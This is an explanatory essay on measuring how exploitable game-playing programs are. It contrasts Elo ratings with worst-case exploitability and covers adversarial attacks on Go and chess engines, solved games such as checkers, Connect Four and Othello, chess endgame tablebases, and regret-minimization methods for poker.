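# Chess Engines, Solved Games and the Limits of Exploitability in Game AI

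## What it means to exploit a game program

Game-playing programs choose moves in games such as chess, Go, checkers, backgammon and poker. Researchers have built them since the 1950s, partly because games have exact rules and definite results, so anyone can check whether a program has improved. The best programs now play far above human level. Stockfish 15.1, a free chess engine (a program that plays chess), was rated above 4000 on some lists in late 2022. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. These ratings are only roughly comparable because they come from separate groups of players, but Stockfish is clearly stronger.

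A very strong program can still have a simple weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, even though the program they trained lost to human amateurs. Nobody has published a comparable exploit against the best programs for checkers, limit poker, backgammon or chess. In checkers a proof rules one out, and in limit poker a calculation caps what any opponent could win. For backgammon and chess, the case that no such exploit exists rests on attacks that failed or that nobody attempted. Comparing these games requires measuring both a player's average result and its worst result, because a player with an excellent average can still have a terrible worst result.

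### Average results: the Elo rating

The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. The formula can also convert a match result into a rating difference. In an example from the Stockfish developers, one engine won 19 games, lost 2 and drew 79. Its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of about 60 points, even though it won more than nine times as often as it lost.

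An Elo rating summarizes average results against a particular pool of opponents under particular conditions, so it changes with the time limit, the starting positions or the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in preliminary tests, the ratings of unchanged programs moved significantly when the set of other programs in the tournament was altered.

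A deeper limit of Elo is that it gives each player only one number, so its predictions for different pairs must be consistent with each other. If A scores 55% against B, and B scores 52% against C, the formula predicts 57% for A against C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example with the same first two results in which A beats C 90% of the time, and no three ratings can reproduce all three results. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are worse still, and the same paper cites earlier studies that found such violations among Go programs and in human chess. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) finds that for many real players the order does hold (if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C), which is why chess, basketball and football all use Elo. Elo ranks the members of a pool reasonably well, but it was never meant to predict how a player will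 do against an opponent sought out specifically to beat that player.

### Worst results: exploitability

Exploitability is the measure for that. It applies most cleanly to two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other side loses. Write p for the program's strategy (a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly with some randomness), q for the opponent's strategy, and u(p, q) for the program's average result when the two meet. The value of the game, v, is the best result that the program's side can guarantee against every opponent:

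v = max over p of min over q of u(p, q)

By the minimax theorem, the order of "max" and "min" makes no difference, so a perfect opponent can hold the program's side to v but no lower. If both players are perfect, the program's side gets exactly v.

Now fix p. The best response to p is the strategy b(p) that makes u(p, q) as small as possible. It may be a dreadful strategy against anyone else. Exploitability is the program's shortfall against it:

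exploitability of p = v − u(p, b(p))

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no opponent can push the program's average below v.

In chess White moves first, so the two sides may have different values, and researchers average the shortfall over both. Nobody knows what perfect play is worth to either side, but the two values add up to the one point at stake, so their average is always 0.5. The exploitability of a chess engine is therefore 0.5 minus its average score, as White and as Black, against the best responses to its play. This formula doesn't depend on the unknown value of chess, but it still requires the best responses, which nobody can compute for a game this large.

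Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors can be calculated by hand. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the game's value v is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player wins with scissors (30%) and loses with rock (40%), for an average of −0.1 points a round. The average is 0 against an opponent who always plays rock and +0.1 against one who always plays scissors. The opponent's best response is therefore to always play paper, and the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1.

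An ordinary tournament would hardly reveal how exploitable a player is. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) studies three players who start from equal probabilities and gradually come to favour rock, paper and scissors respectively. When each plays its favoured move 40% of the time, the paper-leaner beats the rock-leaner by only 0.01 points a round, the scissors-leaner beats the paper-leaner by the same amount, and so does the rock-leaner against the scissors-leaner. All three therefore average zero and end with equal ratings, although each would lose 0.1 points a round to an opponent outside the pool who always played the counter to its favoured move.

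A player with low exploitability may still win little. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses all three options equally often has exploitability zero but will only break even against someone who always plays rock, as Timbers and colleagues point out. They measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with a handful of cards. A program trained with a standard learning method lost 0.72 units a game to a near-perfect opponent, while the best response to that program would have won about 2.4. The near-perfect opponent played safely rather than trying to exploit mistakes, and it won only about 30% of the possible amount.

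A program can do well against ordinary opponents and still lose almost every game to one trained to beat it. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of programs for competitive Pokémon battles, took the agent with the highest Elo in each of four settings and trained a dedicated opponent against it. After three million training steps, each dedicated opponent was winning about 100% of its games. The best agent in the study had won matches against a human who had qualified for the game's World Championships.

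### The replayed line

Chess offers a more extreme example than rock-paper-scissors. If an engine always plays the same move in the same position and has lost a game as Black, an opponent with the record of that game can repeat White's moves in order. The engine will give the same replies and lose every time the opponent does this. It therefore scores zero as Black against this opponent, the lowest possible score.

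An engine's Elo rating barely reflects whether an opponent can beat it by replaying a known line. If an engine scores 90% against a pool of a thousand opponents and one of them learns such a line, the engine's average score falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point and its rating by less than two points. The replay would work just as well whether the engine was rated 2000 or 4000.

Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability, the maximum, as a program that resigns every game. For a program that never varies its moves, exploitability is almost useless as a measure of how good the program is. They suggest asking instead how hard the winning strategy is to find, for instance how much training an attacker needs. That seems right for chess, because an imperfect engine that never varies its moves very likely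 has a losing line, and the more interesting question is usually whether anybody could find it and use it.

People found ways to beat chess programs repeatedly. Hyatt (1999), who wrote the engine Crafty, reported that it played over 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers. A favourite tactic of its human opponents was to find a weak line in its opening book (a stored list of opening moves), work out a win, and replay that game many times. Hyatt at first edited the book by hand after each discovery, then made Crafty adjust its choice of openings automatically according to its results. Programmers could also use this tactic against rival programs. *What to do against a learner* (Ban, 1998) repeated a rumour that the makers of one commercial program had filled its opening book with games played in advance against its rivals, including the engine Hiarcs, on the same machine and at the same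 time limits as a well-known rating list.

Early defences against exploitation were limited. According to ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, the Elite Avantgarde chess computers played their second-best move if their evaluation of the position had dropped sharply right after the preferred move in an earlier game. Later engines stored such positions in a file. Both methods recognise only identical positions, so an opponent can still exploit the same weakness through a slightly different position.

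Ban recommended the simpler approach of varying the moves at random, for example by slightly changing the weights in the engine's evaluation before each move. If an engine chooses evenly between two nearly equal moves at six points along the losing line, the replay succeeds on average only once in 64 games. Modern engines already vary their moves to some extent. According to a post in the Talkchess forum thread *Stockfish randomicity*, a search on a single processor thread is repeatable, but changing any setting, even the size of the memory table, produces different moves, and a search on several processor threads is not repeatable.

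### Which failures count as exploits

From here on, an exploit means a way to beat a program repeatedly, using legal moves, without having to play better than it in general. The replayed line is an exploit, but a fragile one, because a little randomness can defeat it.

A general strategy is much more serious because it works from many positions and against varied replies, so randomizing the program's moves does not help. The attack on KataGo was of this type, and human experts could learn it and carry it out without a computer. People who worry that a superhuman program may have a hidden weakness usually have this type in mind.

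An opponent can exploit an engine's misjudgment of a position only if they can steer the game there from the starting position, while the engine chooses half the moves, and the mistake then worsens the engine's result. Every strong chess engine misjudges some positions, but many well-known errors do not meet both conditions. Software faults are not exploits under this definition. For example, the Stockfish developers say the engine may crash if given an illegal position, but such a position cannot arise in a legal game.

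Some cases are borderline. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a Go program of their own, the attacker learned to reach final positions where human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to the program. The computer rules counted those stones, so the attacker won. This still fits the definition, because the program had trained under the same rules and confidently predicted a win until the end of the game, though one can fairly call the result a dispute about scoring.

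An engine can lose to an exploit or simply to a better engine. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues look for a cycle: the attacker beats the program, the program beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the attacker. They also count the attacker's computing time, since a copy of the program trained for longer would also beat it without revealing any particular weakness.

### How game programs choose their moves

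Whether a program has exploitable weaknesses depends on how it picks moves. Nearly all strong programs combine search, which examines possible future moves and replies, with evaluation, which estimates which side is better off in a position without looking further ahead.

The basic form of search is minimax. The engine lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to a fixed depth. It evaluates the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer while examining fewer positions. Suppose the engine has established that move A leaves it at least slightly ahead, and the first reply it examines to move B leaves it a pawn down. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because the opponent can already make B worse than A.

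Even so, the number of positions in chess grows too fast for engines to search them all. White has 20 possible moves at the start and usually more later, and the Stockfish developers estimate that a complete search, at millions of positions a second, would get no deeper than 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves. So engines also discard moves that merely look poor, search doubtful ones less deeply, and follow important ones, such as checks, further. At the end of each line they keep searching tactical moves until the position is quiet, a step listed in Stockfish's *General terms* as quiescence search. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 moves per half-move, or some 640 million positions in all. Unlike alpha-beta, this selection relies on guesses, and although they are very good, Stockfish misses some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth.

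For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, adding up terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and mobility. Stockfish now uses NNUE, a small neural network trained on a large set of positions and fast enough to run inside an alpha-beta search. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, the developers removed the hand-written evaluation from the code in August 2023.

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) contrasts this line of engines with another, which began with DeepMind's AlphaZero and continues in the open-source Leela Chess Zero. These use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree one position at a time. The program starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those that have done well so far or that its neural network rates as promising, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position,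 and the program updates the average evaluations along the path and starts again. When time runs out, it generally plays the move it has visited most. These engines rely more on the network and search fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, while the Stockfish it defeated examined 70 million.

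AlphaZero's network learned by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network so that its suggested moves came closer to those the search had preferred and its evaluations came closer to the actual results. A better network improved the search, which then supplied better training examples. Tricks that are easy to discover turn up during this self-play, and the program learns to answer them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that idealised forms of self-play provably converge on unexploitable play. Practical self-play has no such guarantee. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a program which trains only against its current self can overfit, becoming good at beating only opponents that play as it does.

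An endgame tablebase stores the exact result of every position with few pieces left. An engine that reaches one of these positions can look up the result instead of estimating it, which leaves no evaluation errors for an opponent to exploit.

### Proof, computed bound, failed attacks

Evidence that a program is hard to exploit comes in three grades, and they differ a good deal in what they rule out.

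The best evidence that a program can't be exploited is a proof. When a game is weakly solved, researchers know its value from the starting position and a strategy that guarantees that value against every possible opponent. A program that follows this strategy has zero exploitability.

A computer can also calculate a bound on how much any opponent could win against a program. Once the program's strategy is fixed, finding the best response is a one-player problem, which a computer can solve if the game is small enough. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this exactly for its test games, on the grounds that trials against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs. The calculation is much harder for larger games. Timbers and colleagues describe it as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points.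 No-limit hold'em has around 10^160 and Go about 10^170.

For larger games, the only evidence of exploitability is the record of attacks. If an opponent holds the program 0.3 below the value of the game, the program's exploitability is at least 0.3. But a failed attack does not show that exploitability is low, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Timbers and colleagues encountered this problem in chess when they trained an attacker against successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program. The attacker beat an early version but made no progress against later ones. Yet even the fully trained program could beat Stockfish only up to level 5 of its adjustable strength settings, so full-strength Stockfish would surely have found wins that the attacker missed. The researchers attributed the attacker's failure to "lack of signal": an attacker that starts from random play and never wins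 a game has nothing to learn from.

A failed attack is therefore better evidence of robustness when the attacker is stronger. Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty in Go and overcame it by training their attacker first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. If an attack on that scale, with similar graduated training, failed against a chess engine, it would be real evidence that the engine is robust, though still well short of a bound on its exploitability.

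## Games solved by exhaustive computation

Nobody needs to test a checkers program against trained attackers, because a computation has already covered everything an attacker could do. Researchers have also solved Connect Four and several smaller games, and one claimed in 2023 to have solved Othello. How much a solution protects a program depends on how much of the game the solution covers.

### Three grades of solution

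*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) sorts solved games into three levels, all of which apply to games without chance or hidden information.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position but have no strategy for reaching it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to link two opposite edges. Exactly one of them must succeed. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy. This proof doesn't show which moves are good, and on large boards nobody knows the strategy. A Hex program therefore can't use the proof to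 choose its moves, and it might lose every game to a well-chosen opponent.

Checkers is weakly solved, which means that researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a strategy that guarantees it against any opponent. A program that follows the strategy needs a reply to every move the opponent might make, but only in positions that its own moves allow.

A game is strongly solved when researchers know the result of every position that can arise in play, as they do for the seed-sowing game Awari. A program with this information can take over a game at any point, even just after a blunder, and get the best result still available.

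The first player wins Connect Four with perfect play, so a perfect program that moves second will lose to a perfect opponent. Its exploitability is still zero, because the game's value for the second player is a loss.

### Working backwards from the end

The usual way to solve a game strongly is retrograde analysis. The computer starts with finished positions, whose results follow from the rules, and works back using two rules:

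- The side to move wins if at least one of its moves leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- The side to move loses if every one of its moves leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

The computer applies these rules repeatedly until it can label no more positions. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win from them.

The chess ending of king and rook against king is small enough to follow by hand. In the positions below, White's king stands on b6.

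| Step | Black king | White rook | To move | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a8 | c8 | Black | Black has lost | Checkmate |
| 1 | a8 | c1 | White | White wins | Rook to c8 reaches step 0 |
| 2 | b8 | c1 | Black | Black loses | The only legal move, king to a8, reaches step 1 |
| 3 | b8 | c2 | White | White wins | Rook to c1 reaches step 2 |

At step 3, White can also make a tempting mistake. If White checks with the rook on c8, Black's king captures it, and the game is a draw because only the kings remain. To label that rook move correctly, the computer must already have the result of the ending with one piece fewer, so programmers build these tables in order, starting with the fewest pieces.

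In Connect Four the players only add discs, so positions cannot repeat, and a computer can work back from the full board of 42 discs one move at a time. James Allen first solved the game in 1988, and Victor Allis did so independently 15 days later. John Tromp then built a database of every position after eight moves and used a fast search for later positions. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a table of the whole game. His program stored whole sets of positions in a compact graph of yes/no questions about the board, rather than listing them one by one. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core, and the table fills 89.6 gigabytes. It confirms that the first player wins by starting in the centre, on the 41st move if both sides play perfectly. Böck's counts of possible positions matched Tromp's, and his results agreed with an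 earlier partial solution. Because the programs were written separately, this agreement is strong evidence that the results are correct.

### Chinook before and after the proof

Checkers is far too large for such a table. It has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that even a well-compressed table of all of them would need 10^18 bytes.

The checkers program Chinook began in 1989 as an attempt to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly won their title match in 1992. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

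The version of Chinook that played Tinsley chose its moves by alpha-beta search and evaluation, with exact tables for some endings. Tinsley may have won without an exploit, just by playing slightly better. But even in 1996, the evidence for Chinook's strength was its results. It still estimated the value of most positions, so it could have had a losing line that no one had found.

To rule that out, the team computed backwards from the end of the game and forwards from the start until the two calculations met.

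The backward part was retrograde analysis. The team had tables for up to four pieces in 1989 and up to eight in 1996, when the project stalled because the remaining problem was too hard for existing computers. Work resumed in 2001, and the eight-piece tables, which had originally taken seven years to compute, took a month. By 2005 the team had the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. These 39 trillion positions were compressed into 237 gigabytes, but they make up less than a ten-millionth of all checkers positions.

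The forward part had to show that each side can reach one of these stored positions without losing. Such a proof takes less searching than examining every move for both sides, because the side trying to draw needs only one good move in each position, although it must be able to answer all of the opponent's moves. Black moves first in checkers, so to show that Black can draw, the team had to prove only that one opening move, from square 9 to square 13, doesn't lose to any of White's seven replies. To show that White can draw, the team needed one reply that doesn't lose to each of Black's seven possible first moves, and it could choose whichever reply was easiest to prove. Against the move from 12 to 16, human experts thought that one of White's replies lost, so the team used a different one in the proof.

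A managing program kept the growing tree of moves and sent positions to other computers, about 50 on average in the final year. Chinook examined each position first, usually for about 15 seconds. If it found no definite result, a second program searched for a proof for about 100 seconds. Chinook's human-written evaluation also guided the search. The manager began by treating positions with very good scores as wins and completed a proof on that assumption. It then raised the required score and started again, until only proven wins counted, so the finished proof doesn't depend on the evaluation.

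The interim paper *Solving Checkers* reported that the first opening solved was a draw and estimated that roughly 50 more would be needed. The finished proof needed only 19 openings. According to the news report *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), the computation finished in late April 2007. It showed that the game is a draw, as grandmasters had long expected. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, a tiny fraction of those in the game, and the saved part of the proof contains about ten million.

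Schaeffer and colleagues worried that such a long computation might contain errors, so they checked all the results for consistency, and some of the calculations were repeated independently. They also developed a new method for a known problem, in which whether a position counts as a draw by repetition may depend on the route players took to reach it. They compared the main lines with published human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis.

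### The claim about Othello

Othello has about 10^28 positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced that the game had been weakly solved and that perfect play from the start leads to a draw.

Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program, to predict the results of positions and then to prove them. The game begins with 60 empty squares. Edax quickly estimated the results of all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, a total that counts mirror images once and excludes positions with no legal move. From these Takizawa selected 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the starting position is a draw. To prove those results, he used positions with 36 empty squares, from which a modified Edax could search to the end of the game. Whenever a result contradicted a prediction, he corrected the prediction and worked out which further positions he needed. The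 proof required about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax examined 1.5 × 10^18 positions on a company supercomputer.

The blog Computational Complexity (2023) cautioned soon afterwards that nobody had refereed or independently verified the work. As of October 2026, there still seems to be no journal version or published recomputation. Takizawa did release his code and results, and most of the calculation ran on machines with error-correcting memory. The claim is probably right, and expert players had expected a draw. But it has been verified less than the checkers proof, and much less than the Connect Four result.

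### Where the guarantee stops

A weak solution doesn't cover positions that the program's own moves would avoid, so an opponent can't exploit the gap by steering the game into one. Tournament rules, however, can start the game from such a position. Checkers players consider the normal starting position boring, so tournaments choose the first three moves by random draw. The published proof contains only 19 of the roughly 300 such openings. For many of those 19 it proves only that Black can't win, and one is a proven loss for Black. A program that had to start from an arbitrary tournament opening would often face positions the proof doesn't cover, and in some openings no program could avoid losing to perfect play.

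The guarantee also depends on thinking time. The checkers team saved only the upper part of its proof, so a program following it must recompute the rest during the game, which takes about two minutes per search. The Othello program relies on Edax for the last 36 squares, and Takizawa acknowledges that some of those positions need a lot of computation. In a blitz game, either program might have to choose a move before its search finishes.

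A perfect program may fail to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes, like a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often. In a game that is a draw with perfect play, a strategy that always draws meets the definition of a weak solution. The proof may contain no winning reply to a blunder, because proving the draw didn't require one. Takizawa says his program isn't guaranteed to take advantage of blunders.

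*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposed a grade of solution between weak and strong. A semi-strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise when at least one player makes no mistakes, along with a best move for that player. A program using it would exploit every mistake that changed the result. Takizawa computed one for Othello on a 6 × 6 board, where an earlier attempt to list all reachable positions had run out of storage after four trillion. Computing one for the full-size game is not yet feasible. A semi-strong solution also treats all drawing moves as equally good, so it cannot help a program choose the one most likely to lead a human into a mistake.

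A bug in the proof would be more serious. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a wrong result 40 moves into the tree would almost certainly not change the overall verdict, because the error would have to carry through all the choices above it. This is a good argument that checkers is a draw, but a weaker argument that the program is safe, because an attacker doesn't choose moves at random. If the program's strategy relies on a position that the proof wrongly lists as a draw, an opponent who finds the mistake can steer the game there and win repeatedly. Checkers would still be a draw, and the programmers could probably repair the strategy by choosing another move somewhere above the error, but the program would be exploitable until they did. Such an error, if there is one, would presumably be very hard to find.

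A solution applies only to the exact rules its programmers used. The checkers proof covers the variant popular in North America and the Commonwealth, one of many played around the world. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some endgame tables leave this rule out, so a program that relied on them could pursue a win that takes too long, allowing its opponent to claim a draw.

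### Why chess is out of reach

Chess has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and checkers has roughly the square root of that number. A proof can skip most positions, but too many would remain in chess. The checkers and Othello proofs each examined very roughly N^(2/3) positions, where N is the number of positions in the game. If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would need at least 10^26 positions, which is tens of millions of times the work that went into Othello. Two games are a thin basis for an extrapolation, and chess may well be harder because it lacks the features that limit the other two. Checkers players must capture when they can, which quickly brings the game down to the stored endings, and an Othello game fills the board within 60 moves. Takizawa suggests that chess could be the next great game to be weakly solved, but thinks it might take theoretical breakthroughs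 as well as faster computers.

Chess has endgame tablebases, which researchers build by retrograde analysis. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set for all positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces. With eight, there are about 3.8 × 10^16, roughly 90 times as many, and a game starts with 32 pieces.

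Pawns add to the difficulty because they can promote. To label an ending with one pawn, the computer needs the results of all the endings that promotion could lead to, including those where the pawn becomes a knight, bishop or rook. If programmers save work by allowing promotion only to a queen, some results will be wrong.

Lichess' *Op1* describes a large group of eight-piece endings, found by Marc Bourzutschky, that can be solved without most of this work. In each position, at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote until something has been captured. Only a capture can leave the group, and it leads to a position in the finished seven-piece tables. Lichess now offers the results online, in files totalling 63 tebibytes. They cover only 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games,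 because at least one of the eight facing pairs in the starting position often survives that long. The tables have also settled some old arguments, showing for example that White had a winning position in a 1976 game that Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew.

A complete eight-piece set is a long way off. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, presented a program that can in principle build it on ordinary hardware. He had finished two of the 2,520 tables, and the statistics of the larger one matched Bourzutschky's. Both tables are unusually small because their endings involve several identical knights, and neither ending is likely to occur in a real game. The largest eight-piece ending has about 87 trillion positions, more than twice as many as the entire checkers database, according to a count by Kirill Kryukov quoted in the forum thread *Tablebase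 suggestion* (2026). De Man expects the full set to take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and he now considers finding someone willing to host the tables a bigger problem than computing them.

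## Poker, where exploitability can be measured

In checkers both players see the whole board, so every position has one correct result. Poker players hold private cards, so a hand's value depends on which cards the opponent probably holds, which in turn depends on how the opponent plays. A computer therefore can't simply label positions from the end of the game backwards. For a small enough form of poker, it can still calculate a nearly perfect strategy and work out exactly how much the best possible opponent would win against any given strategy.

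### Why a perfect player bluffs at random

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to analyse by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot and take one card. Ann acts first and either passes or bets a second chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding a second chip, and then the higher card wins. If she passes, Bob can pass or bet. If he passes, the player with the higher card wins the other's chip. If he bets, Ann must fold or call.

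Suppose Ann always bets with the king. If she never bets with the jack, Bob can safely fold his queen whenever she bets, and she wins less with her king than she could. If she always bets with the jack, a bet is equally likely to mean a jack or a king, so Bob does better to call with his queen, which breaks even, than to fold and lose a chip.

Now suppose she bets with the jack one time in three. A bet then means a king three times out of four, and Bob's average result from calling with the queen is

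¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1

which is exactly what he loses by folding. Neither choice gains him anything. But Ann must pick her bluffs at random, because if Bob could predict them he would call only those. A perfect checkers player can make the same move every time, while a perfect poker player generally can't.

### Computing the worst case

A strategy's worst case can be calculated exactly even if it involves random play, as long as the probabilities are available. Suppose Ann always bets with the jack and the king, always passes with the queen, and folds the queen if Bob then bets. Bob can find his best response by considering each card he might hold.

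| Bob's card | What Ann may hold | Bob's best reply | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen (she passes) or king (she bets) | Bet after a pass, fold to a bet | 0 |
| Queen | Jack or king (she bets with both) | Call | 0 |
| King | Jack (she bets) or queen (she passes) | Call a bet, bet after a pass | +1.5 |

When Bob holds the queen, he can't tell two situations apart, so he has to choose one reply for both, weighing each by how likely it is. His winnings average half a chip a hand across the three cards he might hold. If both players played perfectly, he would average 1/18 of a chip, so Ann's exploitability as first player is 1/2 − 1/18, or about 0.44 chips a hand.

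Researchers applied the same idea to two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the four rounds of betting use fixed bet sizes. Before the deal, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind and the other puts in half as much. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gives the number of states in this game as 9.17 × 10^17. A computer examining three billion states a second would need about ten years to visit them all.

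They reduced this to about a day. Much of the saving came from handling all of the attacker's possible hands together. The attacker's hand is hidden, so the program under attack behaves the same way against all of the up to 1,326 possibilities, and the calculation needs to look up that behaviour only once. They also merged situations that differed only in suits when the suits didn't matter, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller, and split the work into 24,570 independent parts that ran on 72 processors. None of these shortcuts is an approximation, so the answer is exact apart from rounding. For a program that always raises, the result matched a figure that someone had calculated independently and posted on a poker forum.

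### Counterfactual regret minimization

The standard way to compute a nearly perfect poker strategy is counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR. It is a form of self-play built around regret, which here means how much better a player would have done by always choosing some other action. One version works as follows:

1. Give every available action the same probability at every decision.
2. At each decision, work out the average result of each action if both players otherwise keep to their current strategies.
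3. Subtract the average result of the player's current mixture of actions. The difference is the regret for that action in this round. Weight it by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to this decision.
4. Add the regret to a running total for the action. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals, and ignore actions with negative totals. If no total is positive, choose evenly.
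5. Repeat for many rounds, then average the strategies from all of them.

The method is "counterfactual" because the weight in step 3 leaves out the player's own earlier choices. The method measures how well the action would have done if the player had deliberately played to reach that decision.

Take Ann's first decision with the jack in Kuhn poker. In round one, both players choose evenly everywhere. If she passes, Bob passes half the time and she loses 1. The other half he bets, and she loses 1 by folding or 2 by calling, for an average of 1.5. Passing therefore gives −1.25. If she bets, Bob folds half the time and she wins 1, and he calls half the time and she loses 2, which gives −0.5. Her even mixture averages −0.875. The regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing, so in round two she always bets with the jack. (The weight for this decision is the same every round, so it can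 be left out.)

Bob has been adjusting too, and in round two he always calls with the queen or king. Ann's bet with the jack now loses 2 every time. Passing would lose only 1, since Bob would bet and she has learned to fold. The round-two regret is therefore +1 for passing and 0 for betting, and the totals become

passing: −0.375 + 1 = 0.625

betting: 0.375 + 0 = 0.375

In round three she bets with the jack 37.5% of the time. In perfect play she would bet with it at most a third of the time. Two updates have brought her close to that range, though the frequency will keep rising and falling for a while.

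The total regret at each decision grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When both players' average regret is small, their average strategies are hard to exploit. This guarantee is much stronger than that of ordinary self-play, and it depends on keeping totals for every decision in the game, including those that good players would rarely reach.

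CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative totals to zero after each round. In the example, passing would start round two at 0 instead of −0.375. If nothing else changed, the totals after round two would be 1 for passing and 0.375 for betting, and Ann would bet with the jack 27% of the time. CFR+ therefore returns to an action that looked bad early on as soon as it proves useful, without waiting for gains to cancel a large negative total. CFR+ also covers the whole game in every round, whereas most versions of CFR sample parts of it.

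The original proof that CFR+ converges relied on a theorem that doesn't apply, because CFR+ updates the two players alternately. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) gave a new proof of the original bound.

### Limit hold'em, "essentially" solved

A team at the University of Alberta used CFR+ to compute a strategy named Cepheus for limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the team's 2015 article, describes the computation. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after removing those equivalent by symmetry. Storing the strategy and the regrets for all of these would have taken 262 terabytes uncompressed, but the team compressed them to 10.9. The program ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 cores each, about 900 core-years, and completed 1,579 rounds.

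The researchers then calculated the best response to the finished strategy. An opponent playing that response would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand from Cepheus. Because they calculated this figure from the strategy itself, the gap in the convergence proof doesn't affect it. They used the strategy from the last round because the average over the rounds was more exploitable.

The calculation also showed that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb a hand. Cepheus wins at least 87.7 as dealer against any opponent, and it holds any dealer to at most 89.7 when it plays the other seat.

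Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because 0.986 isn't zero. They justify the word by imagining someone who knows Cepheus's strategy completely, always plays the best response, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

At 0.986 mbb a hand, this person should win about 60,500 big blinds in total. But luck matters too. The standard deviation (the typical size of a swing) is about 5 big blinds for one hand, and it grows with the square root of the number of hands:

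5 × √61,320,000 ≈ 39,200 big blinds

The researchers required the perfect opponent's expected winnings to be less than 1.64 standard deviations, or about 64,200 big blinds, so that the opponent would finish behind in at least one such lifetime in 20. That is 1.05 mbb a hand, which they rounded down to a threshold of 1. At an exploitability of 0.986 mbb a hand, the opponent would finish behind in about six lifetimes in 100.

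That lifetime, however, assumes human playing speed. A computer playing a thousand hands a second would finish the same number of hands in 17 hours, and over a few weeks it could show clearly that Cepheus is beatable. The size of the edge matters more for safety from exploits. At the imagined human pace, it is about a fifth of a big blind per hour, and no opponent can do better on average.

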